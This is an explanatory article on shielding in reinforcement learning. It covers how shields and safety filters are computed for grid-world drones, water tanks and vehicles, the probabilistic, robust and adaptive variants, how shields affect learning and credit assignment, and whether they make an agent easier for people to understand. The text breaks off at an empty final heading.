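# Shielding in reinforcement learning and whether it makes a learning agent easier to understand

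## What is a shield, and what does it mean to understand an agent?

Shielding prevents a machine that learns by trial and error from breaking a fixed rule. A component called a shield checks each action before the machine takes it, and blocks or replaces any that would break the rule. Computer scientists developed the method for safety, and roboticists have since begun to ask whether people also find a shielded machine easier to understand.

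### Reinforcement learning on a small grid

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone flying over a city drawn as a grid. Each cell is a *state*, and in each state the drone has four *actions*: north, east, south and west. Some cells hold buildings, and a wind blows from the southwest, so an action does not fully determine where the drone ends up. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B, the next cell up, with probability p. With probability 1 − p the wind carries it into the building at 5B. We can turn this into a learning problem by setting the reward at 10 for reaching the target, −1 for every other move, and −10 for a crash, which ends the flight.

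States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model for such problems. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, however the drone got there. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define as the discounted sum of all rewards:

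R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Q-learning, a common way to find such a policy, keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number is the current estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent corrects one entry:

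Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. For example, suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the drone flies north from 2A to 2B. The table's entry for that move is 2, the reward is −1, and the highest entry for 2B is 8. The new estimate of the move's value is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which is 4.2 above the current entry. Because α is 0.5, the agent raises the entry by half that difference, to 4.1. Over many flights, the value of the target spreads back through the table, cell by cell, to the start.

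The table's accuracy depends on which moves the agent has tried. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry (*exploitation*) may never find a better route, so while it learns it also has to try actions whose value it does not know (*exploration*), commonly by occasionally picking one at random. On the first flight all entries are zero, so in 4A the table does not distinguish north from any other direction. If the agent goes north and the wind takes the drone into the building, the entry for north drops to 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. The crash has given the agent a reason to avoid that move.

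Exploration also makes an agent harder for observers to understand. Someone who sees the drone turn away from its target will look for a reason, but the turn may have been random. Having watched yesterday's flights is of limited help, because the table has changed since. *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that learning can make a robot unclear and unpredictable to the people around it, who need to judge what it can do before they decide how to work with it. Part of this problem goes away when learning stops, but nobody has written the policy down in words, and in larger systems a neural network replaces the table.

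### What a shield adds

Könighofer and colleagues sort the methods for making such an agent safer into three groups. In the first, engineers shape the reward, as with the crash penalty of 10. The agent then has to incur the penalty to learn from it. Even a well-trained agent will risk a crash when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. Suppose a gap between two buildings saves three moves but carries a 5 per cent chance of a crash. A crash subtracts 10 and forfeits the 10 at the target, so the risk lowers the expected reward by about 1, while the shortcut raises it by 3. The best policy is therefore to fly through the gap.

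Engineers can instead track crashes with a separate cost function, for example by counting one unit of cost per crash, and have the agent maximise its reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. Extra reward then cannot make up for exceeding the limit. But the limit applies to an average over many flights, so it does not check the particular move the drone is about to make. An agent that is still learning also has not yet found a policy that respects the limit.

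A shield checks each move. Engineers compute it beforehand from a model of how the environment responds and a *safety specification*, a formal statement of what must never happen ("the drone never enters a cell with a building"). In *pre-shielding*, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions and the agent picks from it. In *post-shielding*, the agent picks first, and the shield replaces the choice if it is not allowed. Both work during and after learning. An *intervention* occurs when the shield changes or rules out what the agent would have done. A *permissive* shield forbids only unsafe actions, so an agent that never attempts anything unsafe behaves exactly as if it had no shield. Control engineers call the same idea a *safety filter*, mostly in work on vehicles and robots that move continuously rather than from cell to cell.

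The guarantee holds only relative to the model, a condition that Könighofer and colleagues list among their key points. If the engineers left the wind out of the model, the shield will allow the move north from 4A.

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small component to circuits too complex to verify in full. This component, the shield, monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects the outputs when necessary. One example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may have to handle car sensors, pedestrian buttons, neighbouring lights and the weather, but the shield enforces only three properties: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a step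 in which both are red.

Earlier methods of *runtime enforcement*, which means holding a program to a rule while it runs, halted the program at a violation, inserted or suppressed actions, or delayed actions until the sequence was known to be safe. None of these suits a traffic light, which must show something at every moment. The shield therefore had to correct outputs immediately, without knowing what would come next. Bloem and colleagues also required what they called minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the circuit's output only when it must, and as little as possible, to preserve everything else the designers built into the circuit.

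Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a paper that first appeared in 2017 and was published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. They divided the work in a similar way. For a self-driving car, the shield would enforce general rules, such as stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit, while the learning agent would work out subtler matters, such as how to arrive quickly while driving smoothly. In the hardware setting, Bloem and colleagues assumed that the circuit's makers believed it to be correct, so the shield would seldom have to act. An exploring agent, however, routinely attempts unsafe actions, so a person watching it may see many of the shield's corrections.

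In both papers the shield is a safety device. Angelopoulos and colleagues later let the shield also swap in actions that a robot's user prefers, with the aim of making the robot easier for the user to understand.

### The vocabulary of understanding

Whether a shield can do that job depends on what "clearer" means, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. The usual umbrella term is *transparency*. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) calls it a kind of "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's name for a word with several meanings. In the literature the paper reviews, transparency sometimes means the opposite of unpredictability and sometimes means that the robot offers explanations. For an exoskeleton, a robot that a person wears, it means that the wearer feels no resistance. Most often, it means that the user understands what the system is doing, why,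 and what it will do next.

Angelopoulos and colleagues divided transparency into three parts and had people rate each from 1 to 7. *Legibility* was how well a person understood why the robot moved as it did, *predictability* was how well they understood what it would do next, and *expectability* was how closely its actions matched their expectations. Predictability and expectability can differ. For example, a drone that always takes the long way round by the south will surprise its owner on the first flight, but by the tenth the owner will be able to predict its route.

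Legibility has an older and narrower meaning in research on robot motion. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) treats legibility and predictability as inferences in opposite directions. A motion is legible if an observer can infer the goal from the movement, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal would have expected that movement. These definitions imply that the two properties can conflict, and the paper's experiments supported this.

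Suppose the drone is heading for one of two rooftops, one to the northwest and one to the northeast, and the observer considers them equally likely. The observer expects a first move north with probability 0.5 whichever roof is the target, and a first move west with probability 0.3 if the target is the northwest roof and 0.05 if it is the northeast one. Seeing the drone go north leaves the observer at even odds, while seeing it go west raises the probability of the northwest roof to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), about 86 per cent. The move west is therefore more legible than the move north, but it is less predictable to someone who already knows the target.

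*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) gives formal definitions in this tradition, including one for "explicability", which is close to expectability. These definitions differ from the questionnaire's meanings as follows.

| Term | In the questionnaire | In models of an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | How far the person understood why the robot moved that way | How probable the true goal is, given the movement so far |
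| Predictability | How far the person understood what it would do next | How probable the rest of the movement is, given the movement so far |
| Expectability (explicability) | How far the robot behaved as expected | How close the behaviour is to a plan the person expected |

A result about legibility in one sense is little evidence about legibility in the other. In the robot study by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the participants chose the goal cell themselves, so they had no goal to infer. The questionnaire sense has also changed. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) assigns "why" to a separate component, explainability, and keeps legibility for understanding what the robot is doing.

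Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues distinguish *trust* from transparency. Transparency concerns a person's judgment of whether they can understand how the system functions, while trust concerns their judgment of whether it is reliable or benevolent. Airline passengers trust autopilots they could not describe, and someone who understands a faulty drone very well has good reason to avoid it. More trust is not always better. Alonso and de la Puente discuss complacency, in which an operator trusts a system too much and misses its failures.

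### Felt and tested understanding

Researchers can ask people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they feel they understand an agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure users' opinions and cannot show whether an explanation works in practice. They want researchers to also use tests with right answers. In their example, an agent controls a soldier in a grid world of farmers and skeletons. A participant might have to predict the soldier's next move, choose its overall goal from a list, or say which change to the scene would make it act differently. Gyevnar and Towers also describe weaknesses in these tests. The next move may be easy to guess, and when an agent takes thousands of moves to reach its goal, predicting one of them shows little understanding of its overall behavior.

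People can misjudge how well they understand an agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 100 people explanations of agents playing the video game Ms. Pacman and asked which of four goals each agent was pursuing. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) Accuracy was 53 per cent with the best of four kinds of explanation and 22.5 per cent with the worst, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the four kinds.

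An experiment by Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues hints at one source of the gap. They showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station and separately varied how explainable, legible and predictable its behaviour was. Better explanations raised people's ratings of the robot's predictability more than making its behaviour more predictable did (effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.07, on a scale of explained variation). The comparison is rough because the manipulations may not have been equally strong. Still, people given a good explanation felt better able to foresee the robot's next move, but the experiment did not test whether they could.

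### Explaining and constraining

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a decision produced after the agent has made it, without changing the decision. One kind that Towers and colleagues tested is a saliency map, a picture of the game screen that highlights the parts with the most influence on the agent's next move. A *contrastive explanation* compares the action taken with one not taken, as in "The drone flew west because, had it flown north, the wind could have carried it into the building." An explanation can be both post-hoc and contrastive. When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent's choice and the substitute provide the material for a contrast, and Angelopoulos and colleagues had their robot build its explanations from such pairs.

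A shield changes an agent's behaviour, whereas an explanation changes only how an observer understands that behaviour. An observer who knows the shield's rule can exclude some of what the agent might do next without further explanation, but an unexplained intervention could just as well confuse them. Only one study, with 26 participants, has compared the two approaches, so it remains largely open whether constraining what an agent does helps people understand it better than explaining what it did.

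## How does a shield decide which actions are safe?

An action can be harmless in itself and still leave the agent in a situation where an accident is unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A shield that checked only the next state would act too late. Engineers therefore compute a shield by working backwards from accidents to find every situation in which the agent could no longer avoid one. The calculation is largely the same for pre-shielding and post-shielding.

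### Absolute guarantees

Könighofer and colleagues turn the drone's Markov decision process into a two-player game by removing the probabilities and treating the wind as an opponent. The drone picks a direction, and the wind then picks any outcome the model allows. For example, if the drone flies north from 3A, it ends up in 3B, or in 4B if the wind diverts it. The drone wins if it never enters an unsafe state, whatever the wind does.

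Solving such a *safety game* takes three steps:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every further state in which, whatever the drone does, the wind can move it into a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The marking stops when nothing changes, which is called a *fixpoint*. The states left unmarked form the *winning region*. In each of these states, the drone has at least one action that can lead only to unmarked states, and the shield allows exactly those actions. The drone therefore always lands in a state with another allowed action, so it can stay safe forever. The time needed to compute the winning region grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

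We can try this on a small version of the grid, where buildings fill cells 5A to 5D and the sky above them is open. The drone flies only north or east, the two moves that Könighofer and colleagues draw, but the wind can turn either into a move northeast.

The first pass marks 4A, 4B and 4C. In 4A, for instance, flying east always hits a building, and flying north hits one if the wind diverts the drone into 5B. The second pass marks 3A and 3B, since both moves from either cell can end in a marked cell. The third pass marks 2A, and the fourth marks no new cells.

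The shield therefore forbids flying east from 1A, even though the nearest building is four columns away. That move could put the drone in 2A, and from there three diversions in a row would carry it through 3B and 4C into the building at 5D. The shield does not factor in how rarely this happens.

Many rules concern more than the agent's position, so the game's states must also include whatever else those rules depend on. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a controller that opens and closes the valve of a hot-water tank. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, while between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The game combines these requirements with this rough description of the tank and has 602 states.

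The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. This limit follows from the other numbers, although the specification doesn't state it. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would take a tank at 94 to 100. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because closing it at 3 could let the tank run dry before the valve may open again.

The model can leave out anything that does not affect safety. The tank's shield needs no information about the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn about. For the drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and even the target's position. Leaving features out matters because the number of states grows quickly with each one added. The best current methods handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

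### Allowing a small risk

Absolute shields fail when every action carries some risk. If any sensor might break at any moment, the opponent in the game can always break one, and the winning region may be empty. A *probabilistic shield* takes the probabilities into account and allows an action if the risk of a later violation is at most a threshold ε.

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, which the shield cannot foresee. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. It also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, the *horizon* h. Write risk(s, h) for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of state s. It equals 1 if s is itself unsafe. For every other state, risk(s, 0) = 0, and the remaining values follow one step at a time:

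risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

risk(s, h) = the smallest risk(s, a, h) over all actions a

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability. The shield allows action a in state s if risk(s, a, h) ≤ ε.

In the small grid, suppose the wind diverts one move in ten. From 4C, flying north hits 5D with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets the drone past the buildings, so the risk is 0.1. From 4B, it hits 5C with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to 4C, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. From 4A, the same reasoning gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. With a horizon of four steps or more, the bottom row looks like this:

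| Cell | Risk of north | Risk of east | Absolute shield allows | Shield with ε = 0.05 allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 0.0009 | North | North and east |
| 2A | 0.001 | 0.0262 | Outside the winning region | North and east |
| 3A | 0.028 | 0.2629 | Outside the winning region | North |
| 4A | 0.271 | 1 | Outside the winning region | No action is safe enough |

The absolute shield keeps the drone out of 2A because of an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, but the probabilistic shield lets the drone in.

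It also has to deal with cells such as 4A, which an unlucky drone may reach even though every action so far was within the limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe two fallbacks. The shield can order a fixed manoeuvre, such as braking or landing, or it can allow only the safest action available, which in 4A is north. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, loosen the second option slightly and allow every action whose risk is within a small margin κ of the safest. (MDP is short for Markov decision process.)

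The shield's horizon is limited because even a very unlikely accident will eventually happen given unlimited time, so a shield with no horizon would be almost as strict as an absolute one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time that a safety procedure takes.

A shield can fail to prevent violations if its horizon is too short. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' test environments, an agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but risks slipping into an unsafe state. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent learned to take the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its journeys ended in a violation. With a horizon of 100 steps, none did. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps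 cut violations from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

This kind of probabilistic shield accounts for future risk but not for the risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step example. At each step, the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total probability of reaching a bad state to 0.1, so the agent may take B only once.

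At the first step the shield allows B, because an agent that takes B now and A from then on stays within the limit. If nothing goes wrong, the shield makes the same calculation at the second step and allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times avoids the bad states with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. Its total risk is therefore about 0.34, more than three times the limit, even though the shield allowed each action.

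Könighofer and colleagues knowingly accept this. A shield could remember that the agent has already taken B and refuse it a second time, but they note that such shields are harder to compute and tend to be overly cautious, since they restrict an agent for past risks that caused no harm. Forbidding B altogether would work in this example, but the same approach can leave an agent with no allowed actions in other cases. The choice affects how far people should trust a shielded machine, because someone who hears that a drone's shield has a limit of 0.1 will probably mistake this for the risk of the whole flight.

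*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which shields that judge each step separately exceeded the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. One environment modelled a battery-powered device that handles incoming requests. An agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. One shield blocked an action only if it was riskier than the safest one by more than a set amount. This shield never intervened, whether the limit was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2, so the probability stayed at 0.479.

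An absolute shield prevents every violation and is permissive, meaning it leaves every safe policy alone. Heck and colleagues also prove that for limits strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no absolute shield.

The proof uses only five states, in which a gust at take-off carries the drone into one of two streets with equal probability. In each street, the drone can take a safe route or one that is certain to end in a crash. The limit on the total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the crash route in only one street, whichever it is, has a risk of 0.5 and is acceptable. Taking it in both streets raises the risk to 1.

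Suppose the drone is in the first street and chooses the crash route. The shield has no information about what the drone would have done in the second street. If the shield blocks the move, it may interfere with an acceptable policy. If it allows the move, it must block the crash route in the second street to keep the total within the limit, which will interfere with the other acceptable policy.

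A shield therefore has to make some assumption about the flights it does not observe. Heck and colleagues first try two extreme assumptions. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those flights. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than an absolute shield.

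The third approach starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through choices the agent has tried to make and adds each one to the allowed set if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. In a drone-delivery environment with a limit of 0.2, this shield allowed 65.6 per cent of the actions a reward-seeking agent attempted, compared with 20.7 per cent for an absolute shield. The total risk was exactly 0.2.

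Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the difficulty by giving each state a budget, the amount of risk that the agent may still take. With every action, the agent must also declare what its budget will be in each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget, and a bad state always uses up a budget of 1.

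In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the budget q that remains if all goes well must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.1. The only solution is q = 0, so the agent cannot take B again. If it takes A instead, it keeps its budget of 0.1 for later. In the example with two streets, the agent must declare in advance whether it will use its budget in the first street or the second, which is the information the ordinary shield lacked.

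Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy within this shield keeps the total risk under the limit, and that the best such policy comes close to the best of any safe policy. But the allowed actions depend on the drone's remaining budget as well as its position. Two drones in the same cell can have different options, and an observer could not tell why without seeing their budgets.

### Continuous systems

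Cars and real drones move continuously rather than from cell to cell, so engineers cannot check their states one by one. Instead of marking cells, safety filters for these systems give each state a number that expresses how safe it is. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) explains the standard way to construct such a filter before presenting a new one for a racing simulator.

It starts with a margin g(x), which is negative if state x is already a failure. For a racing car, the margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onwards if the controls are used as safely as possible:

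V(x) = min { g(x), max V(f(x, u)) }

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows x under control input u, and the maximum is over all possible inputs. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 correspond to the winning region.

For example, suppose a drone is 10 metres from a wall and approaching it at 4 metres per second. Each second, it can slow down by at most 1 metre per second, and it then moves at its new speed for that second. If it brakes as hard as possible, it travels another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before stopping. V is the distance to the wall minus this braking distance, so V = 10 − 6 = 4. If the drone is 5 metres from the wall at the same speed, V = 5 − 6 = −1, and a crash is certain even though the drone has not yet hit anything.

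The simplest filter does nothing until V reaches zero and then takes over completely with the safest available input. If our drone holds its speed for one second, it will be 6 metres from the wall and V will be zero. The filter then brakes at full force, and the drone stops just as it reaches the wall. This *last-moment override* leaves the pilot or agent in control for as long as possible, but Oh and colleagues point out that its abrupt interventions can confuse a human operator.

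A *control barrier function* makes the intervention more gradual by limiting how fast safety may decline. In the version that Oh and colleagues use, V may not fall below a fraction γ of its current value in a single step. Among the inputs that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the pilot or agent wanted:

minimise ‖u_wanted − u‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

The function Q(x, u) is the safety value of applying input u now and then acting as safely as possible.

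With γ = 0.5, the filter lets V fall from 4 to no lower than 2 in the next second. Holding the drone's speed would bring V down to 0, so the filter blocks it. Reducing the speed by 0.5 brings V to exactly 2, and any gentler braking would take it lower. The filter therefore applies half the available braking force now, whereas the last-moment override would apply all of it a second later. Both keep the drone from crashing. The barrier function intervenes earlier and more often but changes the action less each time, so counting interventions alone would be a poor way to compare the two.

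Computing V exactly is feasible only for small systems, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Oh and colleagues, even the best grid-based methods can handle only about six variables. Their racing filter receives 133 numbers at each step, so they trained neural networks to approximate Q, which took more than three weeks. The formal guarantee then holds only if the learned function is a valid barrier, which they did not set out to prove. Their evidence that the filter works comes from tests with human drivers.

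### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if the model is correct, and Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won from then on, and the guarantee no longer applies. In the water-tank example, a burst pipe that let in 5 litres a second would have this effect.

The shield also needs a correct description of the current state. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of any state labelled as a collision, but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. If a drone's camera mistakes a glass tower for open sky, the shield will not stop the drone from flying into it. If engineers know in advance that the drone will see only part of its surroundings, they can sometimes compute a more cautious shield, which allows an action only if the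 available information is enough to confirm that it is safe.

Finally, the specification has to be complete. If it covers only buildings, the shield won't protect pedestrians. A safety specification also cannot express requirements such as "the drone eventually reaches its target", because no finite stretch of flight can prove that the drone never will. Könighofer and colleagues call such requirements *liveness properties*. A shield can support them indirectly, for example by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way, but a rule against collisions still allows the drone to hover safely near its base instead of flying to the target.

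### When nobody knows the probabilities

The first condition, a correct model, is often the hardest for engineers to meet. Reinforcement learning is most useful when the environment is not fully known, yet a probabilistic shield needs the exact chance that the wind will divert the drone. Engineers could estimate this chance from past flights, but if the estimate is slightly too low, the shield may allow actions whose risk exceeds the limit.

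Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval that very probably contains the true value. The margin on either side of the estimate is

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where N is the number of times the action appears in the data and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. The shield then calculates the risk for the worst probabilities within the intervals.

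Suppose the wind diverted 10 out of 100 northward flights, and δ is 0.05. The estimate is 0.1 and the margin is about 0.14, so the true probability could be as high as 0.24. If the limit for the move is 0.15, a shield that uses the plain estimate allows it, while a *robust* shield, which assumes the worst case, does not. If the proportion stays the same, the robust shield will allow the move after about 740 flights. With more than one probability to estimate, the shield has to divide δ among them and needs still more data.

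Galesloot and colleagues still judge each state without regard to past risk, so an agent could accumulate risk as in the four-step example. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) prevent this by combining intervals with the risk budget from the 2025 paper. They prove that every policy their shield allows keeps the total risk within the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities. They also prove that the shield becomes less restrictive with more data, until the agent can do nearly as well as with a shield based on the true model.

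The tests covered three types of environment, including a version of Pacman, with intervals set so that all of them would be correct with 95 per cent confidence. The robust shields stayed within the limit, while shields built on plain estimates often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded it when data was scarce. Each measurement of safety used only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is the main evidence for the robust shields.

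A practical drawback of the method is the data it needs before learning begins. That data came from a simulator, in which every action was sampled in every state between 10 and 20,000 times. With too few samples, the intervals in one Pacman environment were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Without a simulator, someone would have to fly a real drone north from 4A many times to find out how dangerous that move is.

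Brorholt and colleagues address the case without such a simulator, where the agent collects the data while it learns. They assume only that engineers know which outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is. The program counts the outcomes of each action, and every 1,000 episodes it updates the intervals and recomputes the shield.

At first the intervals are so wide that a robust shield classes almost every action as too risky. It treats untried actions the same as those known to be dangerous. If it blocked both, the agent would never gather the data needed to relax the shield. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which happens on 5 per cent of its moves. When they applied the shield to exploration as well, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. But exempting exploration leaves some moves unshielded during training,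 which is when the original shields were supposed to make exploration safe.

The adaptive shield eliminated violations on the two roads, where an agent without a shield ended up with violations on 40.1 per cent of its journeys. Near the gravity well, it reduced violations from 99.2 to about 4 per cent. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the final policy was unsafe in about 8 per cent of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5 per cent.

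Brorholt and colleagues attribute the aircraft result to differences in interval width. The agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the intervals along it became narrow. Alternatives it had hardly tried still had wide intervals, so they looked worse even where they were safer. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route, mostly through the fallback rule, which applied when no action met the threshold.

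*Model-free* methods don't use an explicit model of the environment. One example, *ProSh* (2025), combines a risk budget with a learned estimate of how safe the agent could still be if it switched to a backup policy. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theoretical results focus on environments without randomness.

An adaptive shield also changes its rules over time. In three of Brorholt and colleagues' five environments, the agent's reward dropped after shield updates, then recovered as the agent adjusted to the new set of allowed actions. A person who had worked out what the drone could do under the old shield would also have to update their understanding.

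## What does a shield do to an agent's learning?

Even a shield that stays the same throughout training affects what the agent learns, because it changes the actions the agent can try and the results the agent observes. The effect depends partly on whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action.

### Before or after the choice

With a pre-shield, the agent never attempts a forbidden action, so nothing needs correcting afterwards. But the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of allowed actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, such as deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization, have "masked" versions that can do this. Pre-shielding can be difficult to add to an algorithm that has no masked version.

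A post-shield overwrites unsafe actions, so it works with any algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues note that engineers can attach one to an agent that has finished learning, and that the agent needs no information about the shield. But someone has to decide which action the shield will substitute. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest the safest action available, the safe action with the highest Q-value, or a fixed action such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues have the agent rank its actions, such as "east, then north, then west", and the shield carries out the first safe one.

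Könighofer and colleagues warn that a carelessly added post-shield can slow exploration, because the agent does not get to try the action it chose. It can also break the link between an action and its reward.

### Which action gets the reward?

Suppose a building stands directly east of the drone, the air to the north is clear, and there is no wind. The drone chooses east, but the shield sends it north, and it receives the usual reward of −1. As before, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The entries for north and east are both 0, and the highest entry for the new cell is 6. The new estimate is therefore −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, and an entry that moves halfway towards it rises to 2.2. The agent could update its table in several ways:

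| Update rule | Entry for north (executed) | Entry for east (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only east | 0 | 2.2 |
| Credit only north | 2.2 | 0 |
| Credit north and punish east | 2.2 | −2.3 |
| Credit both | 2.2 | 2.2 |

An agent that does not know about the swap will credit only east with the reward. It then prefers the move the shield blocks and has learned nothing about the move it made. To prevent this, Könighofer and colleagues advise engineers to tie the reward to the action the shield executed.

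Crediting only north leaves the entry for east at 0 permanently. Early in training, the penalty for each move may push the other entries below zero. East then has the highest entry, so the agent keeps choosing it and the shield keeps intervening.

Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action and consider two options for the proposed one. The agent can punish the proposed action, for example by using a reward of −10 instead of −1 in the update. The estimate for east is then −10 + 5.4 = −4.6, and its entry falls to −2.3. The drone learns to avoid the building without ever hitting it. Or the agent can give the proposed action the same reward as the executed one. Both entries then approach 4.4 over many flights, so the agent never learns to avoid the building. This is harmless as long as the shield turns every attempt to fly east into a flight north.

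Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case. Punishment makes unsafe choices less attractive but does not guarantee that the final policy contains none.

The choice of update rule also affects how well someone can understand the drone from its table. If both actions get the same reward, east looks as good as north in the table, although the drone will never fly east from that cell. A reader therefore needs both the table and the shield to predict what the drone will do.

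### When many commands have the same result

The credit problem also occurs with continuous actions, where a safety filter typically replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Suppose a filter limits a drone's speed towards a wall to 2 metres per second. Commands of 3 and 5 metres per second then both produce a speed of 2 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

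Many algorithms for continuous actions train two neural networks. The *actor* proposes actions, and the *critic* estimates their value, much as the Q-table does. Training shifts the actor's proposals in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. In our example, an accurate critic assigns the same value to every command above 2, so its estimates give the actor no signal to lower a command of 5.

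Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone that has to balance. Without a filter, the actor reached the best action, which was also safe, after 50 updates. With the filter, the actor kept proposing unsafe actions, and the corrected action was not the best one. In practice, errors in the critic may reduce the problem, because they keep its estimates from being completely flat.

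The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · ‖u − u_safe‖²

Here u is the proposed command, u_safe is the corrected one, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If w = 1, the agent loses 1 point for a command of 3 and 9 points for a command of 5, so the actor can reduce its penalty by slowing down. But the penalty also changes the agent's objective, which now balances performing the task against avoiding correction.

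Engineers can also treat the filter as part of the policy instead of part of the environment. The algorithm then accounts directly for the correction when it adjusts the actor. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs. In their experiments, aliasing was more harmful when the filter was part of the policy, but with a suitable remedy this design matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

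### Why learning still converges

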